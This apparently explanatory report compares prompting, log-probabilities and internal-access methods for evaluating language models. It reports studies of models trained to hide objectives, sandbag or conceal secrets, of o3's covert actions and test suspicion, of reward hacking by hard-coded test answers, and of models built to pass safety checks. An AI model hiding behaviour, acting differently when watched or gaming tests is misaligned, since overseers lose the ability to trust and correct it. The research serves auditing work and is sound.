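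Pasternak argues that models rarely write unrequested emphasis, so both sentences are unlikely as outputs and comparing their probabilities is noisy. A prompt puts the emphasis in the input, so the model only has to judge it. To test this explanation, he replaced the capitals and italics with random strings of punctuation that a model would hardly ever write. Accuracy dropped for both methods, but more for comparing probabilities. Asking the model to choose between the two sentences was now significantly more accurate than comparing probabilities in 12 of 34 combinations of model and wording, up from 5.

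He compares the two methods to production and comprehension. Probabilities show what a model tends to write, while its answers may draw on how it processes what it reads. Song and colleagues also looked for signs that models consult their own probabilities when they answer. One prompt asked the model which sentence it would be more likely to produce. They found no such signs, but Pasternak warns that the conclusion that models don't consult their probabilities rests on failing to detect an effect. If it is correct, a model's reply isn't a report of its probabilities, even when the two agree.

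Prompt wording still matters in these newer models. With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, only one of Pasternak's two forced-choice prompts significantly outperformed the probabilities. The prompts differed slightly in their instructions and in whether the answer began with "My answer is".

The order of the options can matter even more. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 open models on 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs. It presented each pair twice, swapping the sentences labelled A and B, and checked whether the model chose the same sentence both times. A model that picked letters at random would choose the same sentence about half the time. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence on fewer than 5% of the pairs, because they nearly always picked the same letter.

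Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that when a model picks the same letter whichever order two sentences are in, its prompted score measures its preference for a position. This seems too strong for their own scoring method, which averages the log-probabilities of the two letters over both orders. Suppose the log-probability of "A" is higher than that of "B" by 3.2 when A is the correct sentence and by 2.6 when B is. The model answers "A" both times, but the averaged score still favours the correct sentence because the preference for "A" is 0.6 stronger when A is correct. In the study, the base version of Lapa, a 12-billion-parameter model adapted to Ukrainian, never chose the same sentence in both orders but still scored 75.8%. A tester who saw only the more probable letter each time would have scored it at exactly 50% and missed the information about the sentences in its log-probabilities.

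The choice of method mattered less for models that could handle the question. Only four models, all trained to follow instructions, chose the same sentence in both orders more than 60% of the time. Three of them showed no statistically significant difference between asking and measuring probabilities, and the fourth did somewhat better when its probabilities were measured. But these were fairly small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

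### The dispute over grammatical judgments

The two methods led researchers to opposite conclusions about some of the same models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They asked each model ten times per sentence, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

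The models' answers were correct 57.2% of the time, compared with the 50% that always answering "yes" would have scored. Overall, 74.7% of their answers were "yes". For text-davinci-003 the figure was 89.1%, which made it nearly perfect on grammatical sentences and very poor on ungrammatical ones. The models' answers also changed when the same sentence was repeated. Eighty native English speakers who judged the same sentences were much better at spotting the ungrammatical ones and judged them more consistently. Dentella and colleagues concluded that these models were not a sound basis for a theory of human language.

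The inconsistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Dentella and colleagues argue that models should be at least as stable as people because they don't get tired or distracted. But the models ran on default settings, so random sampling alone could have changed their answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7, two successive answers will differ 42% of the time. The changing answers show that the probabilities were some way from 0 and 1.

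Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a matching partner for each of the 80 sentences and compared the probabilities that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave to each pair. The models scored at or near the maximum on everything except center embedding, where clauses nest inside one another, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". People were right only 47.1% of the time on those sentences. The lower the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its partner, the fewer people judged the sentence grammatical, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

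Hu and colleagues also questioned the human benchmark. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. When speakers disagree this much, a model's answer can differ from the answer key and still match many people's judgment.

The people and the models had also received slightly different tasks. People pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could answer in any form. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model they tested except text-davinci-002. Anyone with a chat window could have made this change to the prompt. Both davinci models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which the original study hadn't included, scored higher than the people did. Dentella and colleagues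 had put their sentences online, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that people and models were held to different standards, because people judged sentences one at a time while the probability test always compared two. They looked for a cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using probability alone. Even the best cut-off classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as the original prompts.

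The cut-off test is too strict for raw probabilities. Even for a model that never made a grammatical mistake, any single cut-off that accepted "The ancient crustaceans expired" would also accept "Snails died the old". But Leivada and colleagues are right that choosing between two closely matched sentences is easier than judging one alone, and people can do the harder task.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may favour the correct sentence because people write such sentences more often. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether these comparisons measure grammaticality or likelihood. In the Ukrainian experiment, the two differ for names used to address someone. Standard Ukrainian changes the ending of such names, so Oleh becomes "Olezhe", but on average the 19 models gave the correct form the higher probability in only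 15.3% of these pairs. The correct forms tend to be longer, which lowers their probability, but adjusting for length raised the figure only to 32.3%. The models may well have learned what people usually write, which here differs from what the reference books prescribe. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's internal representations may encode grammaticality separately from probability, but investigating that requires access to the activations.

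The davinci models distinguished most of the matched sentences when measured by their probabilities, but they were bad at pointing out errors when asked. These results are compatible, and which matters more depends on the purpose. A model used for proofreading has to spot mistakes on request, so its probabilities would be little help in judging whether it can do the job. But a score of 57.2% is not enough on its own to judge what a model has learned from text.

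If an interface returns only text, researchers can't run the probability test. They can still improve the question, as Hu and colleagues did, but the davinci models performed near chance even with the improved version. Without the probabilities, a researcher could easily have concluded that these models couldn't tell the sentences apart. Hu and colleagues had only written answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but the missing probabilities mattered less because those models did well. A good score on new sentences is evidence that a model can both make a distinction and report it, but a bad score doesn't show which of the two it can't do.

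### When a model explains itself

Many models now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text, before they answer. Because this text is also model output, it may not describe the computation that produced the answer, although readers naturally take it as an explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 in an addition problem, but it had computed the sum differently (see "What researchers find when they can look inside"). Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

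Researchers can test this without seeing inside the model by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. They then pick one of the other options at random and ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks this option is correct. If the model switches to the professor's answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Because they changed only the hint, they have reason to think that it influenced the answer, even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

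The resulting rates can understate how often a model mentions a hint that changed its answer, because a model that samples its answers will switch some of them without a hint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and 60 of those chains of thought mention the professor, a rate of 30%. If asking again without a hint moves 40 of the 1,000 answers to the same options, the hint explains only about 160 of the 200 switches. If all 60 mentions are among those 160, the rate is closer to 38%.

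Deciding what counts as a mention is also difficult. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, summarises an experiment in which Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The classifiers' estimates of how often the models were faithful differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ten-point difference between two published rates may therefore be due to how the answers were scored rather than to the models.

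*Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. The comparison used only one type of hint and one collection of questions, so the result may not extend to other kinds of influence.

A chain of thought that mentions the professor may still not have depended on the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can also be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the hint might lead a model to look for reasons in favour of option B, write them down, and choose B because of them. The explanation would be incomplete but not false. However, someone monitoring the model by reading its chain of thought without seeing the prompt couldn't tell that the professor had any influence.

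Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* summarises experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half. This method doesn't require access to the weights, but the tester must be able to edit the reasoning and have the model continue from it.

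### Prompting as a behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, argue that prompting is a form of behavioural science and a key part of the study of models, alongside work on their internals. They call it a "category error" to see prompting as a poor substitute for better methods, as these results might suggest. Developers train language models rather than program them, and the resulting models are complex and opaque, so Holtzman and Tan propose studying them as one would a new kind of organism. They add that researchers first discovered many important abilities through prompting, including the ability to learn a task from a few examples.

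Some questions about how a model interprets a sentence can only be answered by asking it. In "John thanked Bill because he", the pronoun may refer to either man. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out that the probability of "he" is the same number in both cases, so it can't show which man the model takes the pronoun to mean. Pasternak's results also support Holtzman and Tan, since asking the larger models revealed an ability that was only partly visible in their probabilities.

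Much prompting falls short of the standards of behavioural science. A psychologist wouldn't draw conclusions about people from one wording of one question, and the grammar experiments give good reasons not to do so with models. Testers should try several wordings, chosen before they see any results, and report the whole range of scores rather than the best one. If a model scores 60%, 75% and 90% on three versions of a question, the 30-point spread is itself a finding. Paraphrases measure sensitivity to wording, but they don't replace new test items.

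Options should appear in every order. For a pair, this takes only one extra question and requires only the model's replies. Yes-or-no tests need equal numbers of items with each correct answer, since a model that always says "yes" will otherwise look knowledgeable or ignorant depending on the mix. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* tested 16 open-weight models and found that they often had such a bias. Easy items also help, because a model that fails them may be having trouble with the format of the test. Babarytskyi and colleagues used subject-verb agreement for this purpose.

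To compare models with people, researchers have to give both the same test, with the same instructions and the same ways of answering. They should also check how much the people agree with one another before treating an answer key as the human standard. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, and argues that the original comparison overestimated the people and underestimated the models. Part of its evidence is that Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model, reached maximum accuracy when measured by its log-probabilities.

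## Experiments that compare output-only testing with inside access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs can't examine an AI system rigorously, and they give five reasons. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately, for instance to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Their results depend on how they wrote the questions, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying problem in place. Explanations based only on outputs often get the causes of a model's behavior wrong. These audits also give engineers little idea how to fix the problems they find.

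The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She accepts three of the five points as true but denies that they are flaws. She says an auditor's job is to determine whether something is going wrong, and finding out where and why is a job for the people who will fix it. An auditor who did both, she argues, would have a conflict of interest, because they might look only for problems they could fix. O'Neil also thinks that explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense, so she doesn't mind going without them. She says her company doesn't guess which inputs matter, but uses all the historical data it can get and looks at how the system treated actual people.

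Suppose a bank has used a lending algorithm for three years. O'Neil would collect the applications and decisions and check whether similar applicants from different groups got similar answers. If one group did worse, that would settle her question, regardless of how the algorithm works inside. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with general-purpose models that may not have been released yet, and with failures that may not have happened yet. A new model has no record of how it treated people, and a record of ordinary use is little help in predicting how a model will respond to a request nobody has typed.

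O'Neil's method also needs more than an online interface, because an outsider with only a chat window has neither the historical records nor a way to replay them. The records come from the company, or from a regulator who makes the company produce them, and would count as outside-the-box access in Casper and colleagues' scheme.

The main disagreement is about systems that pass their tests for the wrong reasons. O'Neil doesn't care about a system's reasoning as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests. This is sensible for a lending algorithm, which can't tell an audit from ordinary use, but consistent passes are weaker evidence when a language model can recognise that it is being tested.

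### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers can measure what extra access adds by running an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. In a well-known 2025 game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and not to reveal that it was doing so. Reward models are networks that score answers during training as a stand-in for human raters, and they overrate certain features of an answer.

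Three of the four teams identified the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the techniques available in the game as behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. It adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without the data failed.

Training data isn't inside the model, and a company could share samples of it without revealing any weights, so this result doesn't establish the value of seeing inside the model. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of the data from the skill of the people using it.

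A later game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, gives clearer evidence against output-only testing. It used models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify these models. A model that hides an ability gives wrong answers, just as a model without the ability would, whereas a secret habit of flattering people shows up in a model's answers.

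### Where prompting did better

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them run the game thousands of times. They trained Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, for a total of 56 models.

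The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. The investigator examined each target 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool, besides ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
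| Unusual prompt formats, which the investigator could use as it liked | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| The same unusual formats, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | No | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped with some models but not others. On average, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the target had learned its behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by 3 to 4 points when the target had received the stronger training.

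One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found it in 8 runs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. With another internal tool, which describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with two of the automated prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 without access to activations. For the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while one prompting tool succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour had been planted.

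Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had already reported something similar for secrets. They trained models to use certain knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model tried to guess the secret. When the questions asked about the secret directly, the best output-based methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender (random guessing would give 50% for gender). In both cases, methods that read the activations also did better than using the answers alone, but the improvement was smaller than with the best output-based methods. No method worked well for the secret word.

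Cywiński and colleagues plausibly attribute the weaker internal results to the fact that a model can refuse to discuss a secret without using it, so the activations in many refusals contain no trace of the secret. When the model answered ordinary questions that depended on the secret, internal readings improved the guesses in most of the settings.

### Why the games disagree

These results conflict less than they seem to. The successful teams in the 2025 game had samples of the training data, and the AuditBench investigator never did, so AuditBench doesn't show what the data would have added. AuditBench also used behaviours that the researchers had confirmed appear in a model's answers. Enough varied prompts will bring out such a behaviour, but they may never reveal an ability that a model withholds.

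AuditBench's scores also depend on how well the investigator, Haiku 4.5, used its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the prompting tools, Haiku never used it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but Haiku kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led Haiku to pursue false leads. A more capable investigator might learn much more from the same internal readings, and perhaps from the prompting tools too.

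The output-based methods also had favorable conditions, because the best ones control parts of the input that a chat service normally fills in itself. Cywiński and colleagues class this as black-box access because it involves only text, but they note that it goes beyond what standard interfaces offer. For someone using an ordinary chat window, the 35.5% in the first row of the table is probably a better guide than the 58%.

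AuditBench's scoring also ignores false alarms, so nine wrong guesses don't lower the score if the tenth is right. Even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs. An auditor of a real model has no answer key, so they couldn't tell which guesses were right or which runs had missed something. *Position* (2026) examines whether behavioural tests can support the safety claims that laws now require. It makes the same point as the theorems about finite tests, that improved prompting still can't rule out a property that a model suppresses during tests.

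### Models that suspect a test

A model can suppress a behaviour during tests only if it can recognise them. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, which roughly means concealing what it was doing. In some runs, o3's chain of thought included speculation that the situation was a test. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed such reasoning, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

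Someone who could read o3's reasoning but not edit it could only have compared the runs that mention a test with those that don't. This comparison can mislead, because a clumsily written scenario might both look like a test and offer less temptation to cheat. The model would then behave better in the runs that mention a test even if its suspicion had no effect. Editing the reasoning avoids this problem because the scenario stays the same. Testing both the removal and the insertion of such mentions also helps to rule out that any interference makes o3 behave worse, since inserting them made it behave better.

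A tester who saw only the final answers couldn't have sorted the runs. But the experiment needed only grey-box access, since the researchers edited o3's chain of thought and not its weights or activations. The unedited test also detected covert actions in about one run in eight, so it revealed the problem but understated it.

Anthropic's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview's activations to measure whether the model suspected a test, which required probes and a tool that turns activations into verbal descriptions. Apollo Research reports the result as 6.5% unverbalized awareness and 0.8% verbalized awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card, gives a fuller breakdown of the model's turns in the test conversations.

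| Signs that the model suspected a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

Someone reading the transcripts would have found such signs in 1.1% of turns and couldn't have told the other 98.9% apart. That reader couldn't have arrived at the 6.5% figure, which by definition counts only turns where the text doesn't mention a suspicion.

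The breakdown also gives some reason to doubt the internal tools. In the 1.1% of turns where the model wrote that it might be in a test, the tools gave a clear signal only about a quarter of the time. The tools may miss a lot, or the model may write about tests without the internal activity that the tools detect. Unclear turns also outnumbered clear ones, so 6.5% is a rough figure.

The percentage also depends on whether one counts turns or whole transcripts. *Section 4a* of the same summary says that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. This is compatible with the figure for turns. If 6.8% of turns showed internal signs, independently of one another, about 30% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn. Anthropic says that the later Mythos 5 has significant rates of evaluation awareness, which is "not always verbalized".

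A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) therefore argues that audits should be based primarily on differences in behaviour, with internal evidence used to explain them. It also warns that relying mainly on internal evidence would make outside auditors dependent on the companies' cooperation. Outside auditors can vary the cues in a scenario, for example by making it look more or less artificial, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. But if the model recognises every version as a test, they will find no difference.

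Intervening on the activations avoids that problem. According to Apollo Research, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat when Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. This is better evidence than the percentages that suspicion of being tested affects behaviour. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and always affects the results of a black-box test. That may be a sensible precaution, but as a factual claim it goes well beyond the figures, since 83% of turns showed no sign of awareness. Apollo Research also isn't neutral, because it tests models for AI companies and is asking for more access.

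### Scoring answers and activations on the same items

Researchers can also score a model's answers and its activations on the same prompts. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) did this with Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. The study used 124 pairs of prompts covering twelve kinds of professional risk. In each pair, one prompt makes a risky request, such as one that would disclose confidential information, and the other changes a few words to remove the risk.

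Minerva complied with both prompts in 59 pairs and refused both out of caution in another 20, so in these 79 pairs it did the same thing whether or not the request was risky. It refused only the risky prompt in 22 pairs. In the remaining 23 it refused both, but it refused the harmless one because it lacked information, which Davide and Collovà treat as a fault in the prompts. Counting refusals alone therefore can't show, for most pairs, whether the model had detected the risk.

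Davide and Collovà then applied the Jacobian lens, which shows what words a model's activations make it more likely to say, and measured whether the model leaned towards words of compliance or caution. In four of the twelve categories, it leaned significantly further towards caution on the risky prompts. But twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. After Davide and Collovà corrected for this, only sycophancy and the disclosure of confidential information remained significant.

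The abstract says that behaviour and internal readings disagree "in the common case", which is more than this evidence supports. Davide and Collovà didn't report how many of the 79 pairs showed an internal difference. With only 4 to 20 pairs in each category, the study may have missed small differences in the ten categories where it detected none, or there may be none. In the other two categories, the internal difference is a correlation, since nobody tested whether changing it would change the answers. The comparison also underestimates how much the text can reveal, because it sorted answers into refusals and non-refusals by looking for certain phrases. A person reading them might have noticed, for instance, that one of two compliant answers included a warning.

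The firmest result in the paper came from outputs alone. Davide and Collovà tested Minerva on 25 facts, using five prompts for each that contained a falsehood about it. When the prompt merely assumed the falsehood, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France", Minerva answered as if it were true for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, Minerva was wrong about only one to four of the facts, depending on the wording.

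Looking inside the model helped to explain the errors. In 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the correct name was among the lens's ten highest-ranked words in at least one of the layers examined. Suppressing the direction for the false name corrected 11 of these 25 answers and made 3 worse, while suppressing a random direction corrected none. A linear probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy at its best layer, but suppressing the probe's direction in the layers where the other interventions had worked corrected no answers.

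*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) made a similar comparison for evaluation awareness. Manek asked 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, whether each of 400 items came from a test or from real use, and ran a probe on their activations for the same items. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 was right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while the probe scored 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The probe also did better than the model's own answers for most of the other models. The smallest Gemma 2 model was an exception, with 77% of items answered correctly and a probe score of 0.76.

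The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the two scores measure different things. The probe is scored only on how it ranks the items, whereas a model's answers can be wrong because it favours one reply, as happened in the grammar tests. Manek also reports the probe's score at each model's best layer, and choosing that layer on the same items favours the probe.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the model's answers with its internal activations on 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as whether it is concerned about having no legal rights. A judge model scored the emotions expressed in the answers, and probes measured representations of the same emotions in the activations. Correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.18 to 0.46, so even at the highest correlation, each measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other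 (0.46² ≈ 0.21).

The judge's scores and Anthropic's probes could both be accurate when they disagree, so their disagreement is not a measure of concealment. The probes respond to an emotion concept whoever it applies to, including the user or a fictional character, and most such disagreements came from answers that described an emotion without expressing it. In one answer, the model described a resistance that was "Not distress exactly". The judge gave the expressed emotion a low score, while the activations for depression were two standard deviations above their average.

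### A model built to pass both checks

An auditor who only observes a model's activations, without changing them, may still miss a problem. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained versions of three open models, each with 2 to 3 billion parameters, that refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply after a small, specific change to their internal state.

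In direct tests, the altered models looked at least as safe as the originals. They complied with 0 to 5% of harmful requests, compared with 0 to 13% for the originals. Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe on each original model to tell refusals from harmful answers. It worked almost perfectly on both the original and altered versions, so it did not reveal a difference between them.

The difference appeared when the researchers changed the models' activations or trained them further. A search for small harmful changes to the activations succeeded on 54 to 86% of prompts in the altered models and 3 to 48% in the originals. Random changes of the same size succeeded on at most 12%. Further training on harmful examples broke the altered models within 5 steps, while the originals took 10 to 25 on average.

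Jiang and colleagues use "audit gap" to mean the difference between what auditors certify by observing a model and what can be reached by intervening in it. (*Position* uses the phrase for the difference between what auditors are legally presumed able to verify and what their access lets them verify.) The gap matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can change its internal state, which users of an online service can't do. The altered Llama model was also more vulnerable to harmful prompts. An automated search for such prompts succeeded on 52% of 25 test behaviours, compared with 16% for the original model. Jiang and colleagues don't claim that prompting alone is enough to exploit such models.

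They also ran their tests on four released models with safety training and a fifth whose safety training had been removed. None of the four showed a large weakness of this kind. The clearest sign was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 harmful prompts after a targeted change and 8 after a random one. Like the models that Bakman and colleagues prepared to fail after an update, the altered models prove that this weakness can exist, but the small survey gives no reason to think it is common.

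### From planted faults to real ones

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what their tools should find, but how they plant it can determine which tools work. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word model without any unrelated conversation, which biased its activations towards the secret and made the internal tools unrealistically effective. In the later version they added more than ten times as much unrelated material, and the internal tools did little better than the other methods at finding the word.

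In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which combination best resembles a future commercial model, so neither figure can be used to estimate the success rate for one. They add that a fault emerging gradually from ordinary training might leave more diffuse traces than a planted one, which would make it harder to find with inside access. It might also appear in answers less often, which would make prompting less effective too.

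In Manek's study, the probe's score for evaluation awareness did not change consistently with model size. It fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as the Gemma 2 models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, while in Qwen 2.5 it rose, fell and partly recovered. These results from small models therefore can't be used to predict whether the internal signal would be stronger or weaker in a model the size of Claude Mythos Preview.

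Counterexamples generalise to other models better than measured rates do. Since Jiang and colleagues' probe gave a clean result for a model with a known weakness, a clean result from the same kind of probe can't establish that a larger model is free of such weaknesses. Similarly, a prompting tool that finds a planted loyalty in a 70-billion-parameter model shows that output-only testing can detect some hidden behaviours, whatever its success rate on other models.

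The measurements on o3 and Claude Mythos Preview avoid both problems, since the models are large commercial ones and nobody planted the awareness in them. But in each case the company that owns the model made the measurement or took part in it. Outsiders can't repeat the 6.5% measurement the way they can repeat the experiments on Minerva-7B and the AuditBench models, which they can download.

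## What online interfaces return and which tests they rule out

Outsiders use most commercial models either through a chat website, such as ChatGPT or claude.ai, or by writing a program that sends inputs to the company's API and collects the replies. Either way, the company decides what comes back. By late 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic returned little besides text, and some tests that researchers used to run on commercial models now work only on models they can download.

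### From the prompt to the reply

The replies in an online interface come from a service, and the model is only one part of that service. A researcher who asks whether people can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, and records the reply as the model's answer, is attributing the whole service's output to the model.

The service first has to select a model. On a chat website, the company chooses it. In an API, the researcher names one, but the same name can point to different models at different times. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that "chat-latest", the name for the latest model in ChatGPT's paid plans, moved to a new version three times between August and November 2026 (see "Measuring a service that changes, varies or is not what it claims").

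A safety filter may also send the question to a different model. Anthropic screens requests to its Fable models with classifiers that it describes as intentionally broad. When they block a request about biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 5 may answer instead, and Opus 4.8 may answer a blocked request about techniques for cyberattacks. A researcher who counted all the replies as Fable's would be averaging over several models. The switch is easier to notice in the API, where Anthropic marks a declined request as a refusal, gives its category, and lets the developer decide whether to send it to another model.

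On a website, the company writes the system prompt, while in an API the developer usually writes it or leaves it out. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that parts of child safety needed improvement. It largely dealt with these problems by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and said it was working on them in training for future models. Someone who tests the model through the API without that prompt may therefore still see problems that someone testing the website does not, and both could be right about what they tested.

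The model may then use tools, such as web search. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released healthcare configurations, which combine some of its models with software tailored to clinical questions. Their web searches use a dedicated index of medical sources, so the advice about ibuprofen would depend partly on what is in the index. Unless the reply cites its sources, the researcher can't tell whether the advice came from the model's training or from the search.

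The newest models usually write a chain of thought before they reply, and the companies withhold it. OpenAI charges for these reasoning tokens and reports how many there were (from a few hundred to tens of thousands), but it doesn't return their text. Anthropic hides the text by default on Claude 5 and later models and gives a summary to developers who ask for one. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, staff confirmed that summaries for o3 had been going missing, especially in long conversations and when the model used tools first. They rolled back the change responsible, but some users said the problem persisted.

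Hidden reasoning can affect the answers to later questions too. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their available reasoning from earlier turns, so from the second question onwards the input may include text that the researcher can't read. Hidden reasoning also makes conversations harder to replicate. On Claude Fable 5.2 and three other recent models, Anthropic encrypts the reasoning so that only the account that created it, or a linked account, can use it. If a researcher replays a colleague's saved conversation from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, so the model receives a different input even though the conversations look the same.

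Finally, a program samples the words of the reply, and further checks may follow. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment during multi-step agent tasks and can stop a conversation for review. This could bias a study of misbehaviour, because the interrupted conversations are probably the ones the researcher most wants to see.

Ordinary software bugs can also affect a model's outputs. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later it fixed a fault in how images were encoded and recommended that anyone affected rerun their evaluations. A tester who had seen only poor answers about images could easily have blamed the network instead of the software that prepared its input.

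Some researchers use an intermediary that offers many companies' models through one interface. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude Sonnet 5 will ignore the temperature setting. A researcher who set it to zero through OpenRouter would get no error and might publish a temperature setting that had no effect. LiteLLM, another intermediary, documents that changing the temperature for Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error, which is less convenient but much safer for research.

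The API is usually better for studying a model because the researcher controls more of the input, but the website is better for finding out what the public gets.

### What the newest models return

The table below compares five kinds of access. A seed is a number that fixes the random draws, so a repeated request should give the same reply. Fine-tuning lets a customer train the model further on their own examples.

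| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | Google: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | None (September 2026) | No field for them in the API (2025) | For the most likely tokens at each step (2025) |
| Temperature | Not adjustable (September 2026) | Not adjustable (late 2026) | Adjustable (2025) |
| Seed | Deprecated, and never guaranteed (October 2026) | No field for it in the API (2025) | Accepted but not guaranteed (2025) |
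| Raw reasoning | Withheld (November 2026) | Withheld, with a summary on request (late 2026) | Withheld, with a summary on request (2025) |
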